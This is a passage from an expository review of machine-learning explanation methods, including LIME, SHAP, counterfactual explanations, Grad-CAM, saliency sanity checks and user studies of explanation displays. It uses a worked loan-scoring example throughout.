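They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and uses a particular set of weights. These weights are infinite for the case with every feature present and for the case with none, so the fit has to pass through both. In the loan model it must return 90 and 10 exactly, and it divides the remaining error equally between the other two cases:

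score ≈ 10 + 50 × income + 30 × debt

This procedure is called Kernel SHAP. Because its formula has to be exact at both ends, it has a larger error in between. It gives 60 to an applicant with a high income and high debt, above the approval threshold of 50, but the bank scores her at 40 and refuses her. An approved applicant who read "50 for income, 30 for low debt, starting from 10" could easily conclude that she would still be approved if she took on high debt. She would not have made that mistake with LIME's weights, although they are less principled.

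Exact Shapley values are rarely practical to compute, because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on only a sample of the subsets. Most models also can't run on an incomplete application, so SHAP defines *v(S)* as the model's expected output given the features in *S*. Its usual implementations fill in the missing features with values from other people's data, as if the features were independent of one another. Shapley values are faster to compute for some kinds of model. In a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value.

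### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations that tell a refused applicant what to do next, which neither of the previous methods does. In its example, a lender turns down a person with an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without needing to know how the model works internally.

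To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an input *c* that is close to the original *x* and gives the desired output *y*. The objective is

min over c, max over λ: λ × (f(c) − y)² + d(x, c)

where the first term penalises missing the desired output and *d* measures the distance from the original input. The search starts with a small λ and increases it until the output is close enough to *y*. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies between people. An unusually large change therefore counts as distant, and the search tends to alter a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes the result easier to read. For yes-or-no features the measure needs adjusting, because the median deviation is zero whenever more than half the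 people share a value.

In the loan model, the refused applicant with a high income needs only low debt, and the one with low debt needs only a high income. The applicant with neither must change both, since either change alone leaves her at 40 or 20. The approved applicant has two equally close counterfactuals, since either a low income or high debt would have lost her the loan. Wachter and colleagues want people to receive counterfactuals for favourable decisions too.

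The search can go wrong if it treats yes-or-no features as continuous. For the applicant with neither feature, if changes in both count equally, the closest point with a score of 50 has an income value of about 0.84 and a debt value of about 0.34. Nobody can have these values, and rounding them gives a high income and high debt, for which the bank refuses the loan.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the smallest change to a student's data that would make the predicted grade average. When they measured change by plain squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which is coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. When they allowed only 0 and 1, it returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The distance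 measure they recommend, with race still restricted to 0 and 1, gave sensible results, such as that an exam score of 34 would have led to an average prediction.

For both black students in the example, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race for these students. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of reaching the other outcome.

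The closest counterfactual may also be useless to the person who gets it. If the bank's model included age, the smallest change might be to make the applicant ten years younger. Wachter and colleagues noted that relevance depends on whether a person can change a feature and how likely the change is in the real world, and that several different counterfactuals may help more than the closest one. Feasibility and diversity later became standard requirements for counterfactual methods. A counterfactual is feasible if the person could make the change and the resulting input is realistic. A set of counterfactuals is diverse if they differ from one another, so that someone who can't raise her income might learn that she could reduce her debt instead. Meeting either requirement usually means accepting counterfactuals further from the original input, and sometimes it is impossible. For example, the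 applicant with neither feature has only one route to approval, so a method can't offer her alternatives.

Feasibility is hard to judge without knowing how features affect each other. A second job raises income and may later reduce debt, but the search treats income and debt as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that an accurate causal model is difficult to build, and that a counterfactual can still help a person spot an error in her data. That defence works better for contesting a decision than for planning. Someone who spends two years paying off a loan needs the advice to be causally accurate and the bank to keep the same model.

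### Samples, references and correlated features

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so running it twice on the same input can produce two explanations. In the loan model, if the draw left out the applicant with a low income and low debt, a linear formula could fit the three remaining cases perfectly with weights of 30 for income and 50 for debt, which reverses the order of the two features. If the draw instead left out the applicant with neither feature, the weights would be 70 and 50. Thousands of draws would almost never miss one of only four possible inputs, but with thirty yes-or-no features, 5,000 draws cover fewer than one in 200,000 of the possible inputs.

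Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. Using more samples helps but takes longer. With 5,000 samples, LIME explained one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, whereas explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes.

However, taking more samples does not determine how local the explanation should be. As LIME's width σ shrinks, the weights in the loan example approach 70 and 50, the effects of changing each feature while keeping the other fixed. If σ grows until all four cases count equally, the weights become 50 and 30. Wachter and colleagues point out that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of importance even for a model with a single input.

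SHAP replaces the choice of width with the choice of reference. The following attributions all explain the same score of 90.

| Method and setting | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, each change halves the weight | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| LIME, very small width | 70 | 50 |
| SHAP, compared with low income and high debt | 50 | 30 |
| SHAP, compared with the average of all four kinds of applicant | 30 | 20 |
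| SHAP, compared with high income and high debt | 0 | 50 |

The uniqueness proof shows that Shapley values are the only acceptable division once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. Each of the last three rows uses a different definition, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one row over the others.

The reference matters even more for the applicant with a low income and high debt. If the bank compares her with an applicant just like her, both of her Shapley values are 0, although changing both features would raise her score by 80 points. If it compares her with the approved applicant, the values are −50 for income and −30 for debt. The second comparison is better for explaining why she was not approved, but she can't tell from these values that neither change alone would be enough. She can tell that from her counterfactual.

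Correlated features create a further choice, between the marginal and conditional value functions that Sarpong and Commey distinguish. A marginal function replaces an absent feature with values from the reference data regardless of the applicant's other features, while a conditional function uses only values that occur together with those features. The two give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent.

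Suppose another bank ignores debt and computes 10 + 80 × income. Half of its applicants have a high income, half have low debt, and 80% of those with low debt have a high income. The average score is 50, and an applicant with both favourable features scores 90. Marginal SHAP attributes all 40 points above the average to income. Conditional SHAP attributes 28 to income and 12 to debt, because applicants with low debt are more likely to have a high income. The 12 points fairly describe what debt indicates about the score, but paying off her debt would not raise the applicant's score.

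The marginal version avoids that error but runs the model on combinations that may never occur. If no past customer had both a high income and high debt, the model's score for that combination isn't based on any data, but marginal SHAP would still use it. LIME has the same weakness because it deletes parts of the input regardless of which ones belong together. A dishonest company could exploit this by training its model to detect these artificial inputs and produce fair outputs only for them.

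### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. They minded when two explanations named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One participant described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another. Differences in the numbers themselves didn't bother participants, as 24 of them considered the numbers incomparable between methods.

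Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these complaints and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Their data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several individuals. For the news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. Agreement tended to fall as the models became more complex and the features more numerous.

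The methods may disagree because they measure different things. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and both measure how sensitive the output is to a small change. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and both measure a contribution relative to a reference. Methods from one pair consistently disagreed with methods from the other. The two measures can differ because a feature can contribute a lot to a score even when changing it slightly would have no further effect. Sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than usual.

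For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked with patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Agreement therefore seems to depend on how finely the input is divided as well as on the method.

Practitioners have no good way to resolve these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

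*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about the approved applicant if both use the applicant who has neither feature as the reference, yet either set of numbers could lead readers to believe, wrongly, that she could afford to run up debt.

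### Why a feature score may not predict a change

That mistake is one case of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model just adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. People often use such methods to answer questions about small changes, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to a feature at all.

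The difficulty arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and both give 40 points to the reference income of £20,000 and 70 points to an applicant's income of £50,000. Because income is the only feature, any complete method must assign it +30 at both banks. But the first bank's score may still be rising with income at £50,000, while the second bank's may have peaked at £45,000 and be falling. The attribution depends only on the scores at the two incomes, so it doesn't show whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the applicant's score, which is what she wants to know.

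Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any attribution and any local behaviour. Whatever a model does near the input, they can adjust what it does further away until the attribution takes any value they like. They state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose a user looks at the attributions and decides whether the output is rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the chance that she detects a falling output when it is falling, and specificity the chance that she correctly rules it out when it is rising, each for the least favourable model. Then

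specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires that the features can vary continuously (or at least take more than a few values), that the reference data include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them. The theorem shows that a short list of reasonable properties, all of which SHAP has, guarantees little about the model's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can have all of these properties at once, which is a different claim.

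The proof concerns the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the methods work better on trained ones. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, changed individual features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The axioms that were supposed to make SHAP more reliable than LIME did not help with these tasks and probably hurt. In the loan model, for example, losing high income would lower the approved applicant's score by 70 points, and losing low debt would lower it by 50. These add up to 120, so a method whose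 attributions must add up to 80 has to understate at least one of them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further and proves that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the loan model, an explanation that gave 30 points to income, 10 to low debt and 40 to the pair would reproduce the bank's formula exactly. But thirty features have 435 pairs and many more larger groups, so somebody has to choose which groups to show.

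Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly, by changing a feature many times and checking whether the output responds. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then *n* random queries over a range δ detect a response of size ε with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and they never detect a response that doesn't exist. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. A bank could easily run these queries on its own model, but an applicant could not.

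### Replies and recent work

SHAP correctly divides the difference between an output and a reference, but it was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. Many people therefore use it too broadly. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A hospital that relaxed its criteria on that basis would be relying on an inference that Shapley values do not support.

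A more modest defence treats attributions as clues. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes no side on whether local explanations achieve transparency and treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. LIME's newsgroup example fits this role well. A developer could see that something was wrong without knowing the exact weight of "Posting", and could confirm the suspicion by deleting the headers and testing again. A clue is less useful to a refused applicant, who usually has no way to run such a check.

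Sarpong and Commey (2026) accept that every attribution method makes assumptions, conclude that researchers should report them, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is persuasive for the five rows of loan attributions above, since each follows correctly from its settings, but less so when someone has a definite question. If the approved applicant asks how many points she would lose if she had high debt, the answer is 50, and an attribution of 30 is the wrong answer even if its assumptions are fully documented.

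In *xai_evals*, Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025) present a software package from the company AryaXAI that generates explanations with LIME, SHAP and other methods and automatically scores them for faithfulness and stability. They argue that the field still lacks a standard framework for assessing explanations. Their definition of faithfulness illustrates how hard it is to provide one. It multiplies the size of each attribution by the change in output when that feature changes, then averages the products. For the approved applicant, LIME's attributions of 56.7 and 36.7 score 2,900 and SHAP's 50 and 30 score 2,500, but only because LIME's numbers are larger. Doubling every attribution would double the score. If each method's numbers are first scaled to add up to 1, SHAP scores 31.3 and LIME 31.1, but an explanation that attributed everything to income and nothing to debt would score higher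 than both, at 35.

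## How visual explanations are made and what they show

"Visual" describes only the format of an explanation. The approved applicant's SHAP values, 50 for income and 30 for low debt, are the same explanation whether the bank prints them as numbers or draws them as bars. A visual explanation can therefore be local, like a heatmap of one photograph, or global, like a partial dependence plot. It can also be ante hoc, like a diagram of a small decision tree.

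### Five output formats

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, sorted the methods in more than 200 papers into five formats. The approved loan can illustrate all of them:

| Format | What the applicant might receive |
|---|---|
| Numerical | Income +50, low debt +30 |
| Rules | IF income is high AND debt is low THEN approve |
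| Textual | "We approved your loan because you have a high income and little debt." |
| Visual | Two bars, one longer than the other |
| Mixed | The bars with the sentence underneath |

The format of an explanation can differ from the form of the model. For example, random forests consist of rules, but the Feature Tweaking method explains them with a number that measures how large a shift would move an input into another class.

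Vilone and Longo think pictures are probably the most natural way to explain something, and that numbers are compact but dull and hard for many people to understand. They also suggest that rules suit developers, who need to know a model's logic, whereas the public prefers a story about which inputs mattered most. They base this on a 1989 paper, which predates heatmaps of deep networks and so is weak evidence about what people want from the methods below.

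### Heatmaps from gradients

An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows, such as "cat" or "dog", and usually picks the class with the highest score. A gradient heatmap, the basic saliency map, uses the gradient of one of these scores at each pixel. If *y_c* is the score for class *c* and *x_u* is the brightness of pixel *u*, the value at that pixel is

S(u) = ∂y_c / ∂x_u

A single backward pass through the network gives the values for every pixel. Software then typically drops their signs, keeps the largest value across each pixel's three colour channels, and colours the pixel accordingly.

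Occlusion is a more direct but much slower method. It covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* notes that covering one pixel at a time can take several hours per image, so people usually cover larger patches.

Like plain gradients for tabular data, these values measure sensitivity, not contribution. Suppose a model takes a two-pixel image and computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂. The gradients are 3 and 1 for every image, so even a black image, with a score of 0, gets a heatmap that marks the first pixel as more important. To avoid this, some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. Black pixels then get 0, but the heatmap also looks more like the photograph, which causes problems later.

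Plain gradients look noisy, and guided backpropagation is one of several methods that try to clean them up. Most image networks contain units that output zero unless their input is positive, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each of these units during the backward pass. The resulting pictures are sharp enough to show fur, eyes and whiskers, but they are less good at distinguishing classes. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, for which the method produced nearly the same picture whether it was explaining "cat" or "dog".

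### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) to tell classes apart. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each position. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer because filters there tend to respond to recognisable things, such as parts of objects, and later layers often discard positions.

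The method first gives each feature map a weight:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

where A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, the sum runs over all positions, and Z is the number of positions. The weight is thus an average gradient. It is positive if stronger responses from the filter would generally raise the class score. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

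L_c = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k)

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has only two filters, one for whiskers and one for dogs' snouts, and each produces a 2 × 2 map. The whisker map is A₁ = [1, 0; 0, 2], where the semicolon separates the rows, and its weight for "cat" is 0.5. The snout map is A₂ = [0, 3; 1, 0], and its weight for "cat" is −0.2.

| Position | Whiskers × 0.5 | Snout × −0.2 | Total | Heatmap |
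|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The heatmap for "cat" is therefore [0.5, 0; 0, 1]. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph and overlays it. Selvaraju and colleagues give a grid size for two networks, both with maps of 14 by 14 positions, so each position covers a fairly large patch of the image and the heatmap looks blurred. To add detail, they multiplied the heatmap by the guided backpropagation picture and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

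Selvaraju and colleagues cut the negative totals because they only wanted to show what supports the class, and because the heatmaps located objects less accurately without the cut. As a result, the top right position appears blank in the heatmap, like a patch of wall that had no effect, even though it lowers the cat score by more than the top left position raises it. If the signs of the gradients are reversed, the same calculation gives [0, 0.6; 0.2, 0], which highlights the regions that count against "cat". They call this a counterfactual explanation, although it doesn't produce an altered input as the counterfactual methods for loans do.

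Researchers have used Grad-CAM to find faults in networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total for each profession the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%.

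### Partial dependence and ICE plots

Heatmaps need an input with a spatial layout, which a loan application doesn't have. For tables of data, a common visual explanation is a plot of the model's output against one feature. To draw a partial dependence plot for income, one takes a group of applicants, sets everybody's income to the same value, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. Repeating this for every income value gives a curve:

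PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, rᵢ)

where *v* is the income value, *n* is the number of applicants and *rᵢ* stands for applicant *i*'s remaining features. An individual conditional expectation plot, or ICE plot, uses the same calculations but leaves out the averaging, so every applicant gets a separate line.

For the bank's model, with debt evenly split, the average curve is the one already described, from 15 to 65. The ICE lines show what it hides:

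| Line | Score with low income | Score with high income | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with high debt (ICE) | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Applicant with low debt (ICE) | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 15 | 65 | 50 |

The average rises by 50 points, but individual applicants' lines rise by either 30 or 70. These lines diverge in the ICE plot, which shows that the effect of income depends on another variable. Colouring the lines by level of debt would show that this variable is debt.

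Averaging can even hide a feature's effect completely. If a higher income raised half of the applicants' scores by 40 points and lowered the other half's by 40, the partial dependence curve would be flat, and a reader might conclude that the model ignored income. An ICE plot with ten thousand lines is unreadable, so analysts usually draw a sample of the lines with the average on top. Both plots also share a weakness with marginal SHAP, because they run the model on combinations of features that may never occur.

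A single ICE line is a local explanation, and the average of all the lines is a global one. Vilone and Longo's 2020 review describes another pair of plots related in the same way, but these show how much a feature matters to the model's performance rather than how it affects the prediction.

### Synthesised images

A heatmap starts from a photograph that somebody has chosen. Feature visualisation instead creates an image to show what a part of the network responds to, which may be a single unit, a whole filter or the score for a class. It keeps the trained parameters fixed and adjusts the image. The procedure starts with a blank or random image, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for

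x* = argmax [ a(x) − λ × R(x) ]

where *a(x)* is the activation for image *x*, R is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its strength. For instance, if a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ from two pixels that range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and there is no penalty, the search ends with a white pixel next to a black one. For a unit deep inside a real network, the result might be a tangle of stripes or eyes.

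Selvaraju and colleagues point out that such images describe the model overall, not its prediction for a particular photograph. If a synthesised image for the class "dumbbell" contained an arm, this would suggest that the network associates arms with dumbbells, but it would not show whether an arm affected any particular decision. The images can also mislead about the unit itself, because the search finds one extreme input, and a unit that responds to several unrelated things may produce an image of only one of them. Without the penalty the result often looks like noise, but a strong penalty means that the image partly shows what the researcher considers natural.

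Another way to learn about the whole model is to compare many heatmaps. Spectral Relevance Analysis, as Vilone and Longo's 2020 review describes it, makes a heatmap for every image in a dataset and groups the similar heatmaps. An unusual group may reveal that a network recognises horses partly by their riders, which someone looking at only one heatmap might dismiss as an accident.

### The randomisation test

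Researchers long judged heatmaps mainly by looking at them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed checking whether a heatmap changes when the network's learning is destroyed, as it should if the heatmap explains what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested in two ways whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and made a new heatmap after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. A variant of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on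 new images. If its heatmaps still look like those of a properly trained network, they can't explain how images relate to labels. The paper gives the example of a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, their pictures hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues that found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This would explain why its pictures are sharp and why they don't depend on the class.

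Integrated Gradients and the method that multiplies gradients by pixel values gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the values became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. A row of four pixels is enough to show how this happens. Let their brightness be 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, so that a bright object stands on a black background, and multiply them by two sets of arbitrary gradients:

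| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| First gradients | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.48 |
| Second gradients | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.24 |

The two sets of gradients have nothing in common, and the products have opposite signs. But if the software drops the signs, both heatmaps highlight exactly the object, because the black pixels are always 0.

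Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. The researchers worked out why this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area such as the sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes where the sky meets the bird, so the bird's outline appears in the heatmap whether or not the network has learned anything about birds.

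These results complicate an earlier experiment on trust. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using heatmaps of images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. On average, the workers therefore favoured the more accurate network with both methods, yet both methods later failed the randomisation test. The workers may have been responding to differences in the networks' architecture rather than in what the networks had learned.

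### Objections and later use

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the first test's results depend on the images. It tried to control for this by constructing images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third had random parameters. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object each trained network had learned to name, and both produced a visibly different heatmap for the random network. This version of the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

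This is a good objection to ranking methods by a single test. With the two-object images, researchers also know in advance which object determines the correct label. But the objection doesn't make guided backpropagation reliable in ordinary use, because many photographs contain one main object, and for these a user still can't tell whether the method's picture reflects what the network learned or mostly reflects the photograph.

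The test has still become a standard check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both versions of the test to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reviewed the test alongside other measures and noted that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did well on those measures despite failing the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first version to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

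That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's parameters. A program that turned those parameters into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues offered the test as a way to rule methods out.

### Why a plausible picture need not be faithful

A heatmap is plausible if it highlights what a person would consider relevant, and faithful if it highlights what the model used. People can check plausibility at a glance, but checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with the effects of covering patches of 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that their methods were more faithful than existing ones, which holds on this measure, but their heatmaps still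 differed considerably from the measured effects.

Another of their experiments shows that a convincing heatmap may reveal little about a decision. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "cat" a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. Grad-CAM's heatmap for "cat" still covered the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, and it is useful for locating cats. But a user who saw only that heatmap would reasonably think that the network had recognised the cat.

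A heatmap also doesn't show which feature of the highlighted region the network used. If it covers a dog's head, the network may have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the collar. Viewers tend to assume it was the feature they would have used themselves.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares heatmaps with eye-tracking recordings of people viewing bird photographs, chest X-rays and emotional facial expressions. It treats the recordings as the ground truth, and none of the networks had been trained on them. The heatmaps of convolutional networks correlated well with human gaze on general images. The score of another architecture, Vision Mamba, depended heavily on the measure. In some cases it highlighted nearly the same areas that people looked at, but the intensities within those areas had almost no linear correlation with human attention.

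This agreement measures plausibility, although *Bridging Human and Model Attention* calls it fidelity to human gaze. The doctor and nurse classifier would probably have scored well on this measure, because people look at faces too. A network that diagnosed a disease from a sign radiologists had overlooked would score badly, even if its heatmap were perfectly faithful.

### How the drawing affects comprehension and trust

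The way an explanation is drawn can affect what people think of the model, even when the underlying numbers are the same. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this for local explanations of models that classify tabular data. They collected 26 visualisations from 20 publicly available tools and described each by 27 yes-or-no questions, which gives 54 characteristics (a summary in the paper says 44). The questions include whether colour, bars or printed numbers show the direction of a feature's effect, whether they show its size, whether the reader has to infer these, and whether the display includes alternative inputs. The taxonomy classifies how explanations are drawn rather than how they are calculated, so two displays of the same SHAP values can be classified differently.

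They then ran eleven online surveys with 818 participants, about three-quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. Everyone saw seven scenarios in which a model recommended approving or refusing a loan using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The model was unfair, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women on test data. One scenario showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions.

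The first six surveys, with 438 participants, differed only in the display. Two showed SHAP values, one as a waterfall of separate bars and the other as a single continuous bar called a force plot. The other four showed LIME's bar chart, a coloured table from a tool called ELI5, ceteris-paribus profiles (single ICE lines, one plot for each feature) and if-then rules with examples from Anchors. Kaufman and colleagues gave all six the same feature order and contributions, so the LIME survey tested LIME's chart design, not how it calculates contributions.

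Comprehension questions asked what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards a yes or a no. Other questions measured trust and whether participants thought the model was biased. The average scores were:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
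| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this relationship. Each additional point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust, for an indirect effect of about −0.63. The remaining direct effect of comprehension on trust was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly, with a correlation of only 0.33 between their perceived and actual understanding of the model.

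Three experiments used five further surveys with 380 participants, and one of the experiments also reused the ceteris-paribus survey for comparison. The next table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
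|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fair one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display of the same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All these differences were statistically significant. (The paper's introduction gives the last trust effect as −0.19 but calls it an increase.) For the fair model, the researchers required similar approval rates for men and women and for older and younger applicants, which reduced accuracy only from 0.814 to 0.790.

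In the first experiment, which supports the main finding most directly, a clearer display of an unfair model improved comprehension and reduced trust. This reaction is reasonable, since the participants had learned something bad about the model. Kaufman and colleagues also write that high comprehension of a fair model increases trust, but their second experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it changed the model and kept the display the same. Testing the claim would require showing people a fair model with a clear display and with an unclear one.

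The study has other limits. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles were not meant to rank features, so a test that asks for the most important feature puts them at a disadvantage. They also note that gender bias is well known, and that seeing sex on the list may have made participants wary. Some considered even the fair model discriminatory for this reason. Participants also trusted the model much more if they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them, and this effect (1.26) was larger than that of the display.

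The third experiment is the most worrying. It compared a simple display without axes to a more complex one that let participants open ceteris-paribus profiles for each feature. Comprehension was almost the same in both groups, but participants with the complex display noticed less bias and trusted the model more, even though it approved far more men than women. A lender could use the same technique to make an unfair model look acceptable without putting any incorrect numbers in its charts.

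## How common local, post hoc and visual methods are, and why

Four research teams have counted how often researchers use each kind of explanation method, and all four found that most explanations are local. Post hoc methods lead clearly in work that applies explanations to practical problems, but less clearly in work on new methods.

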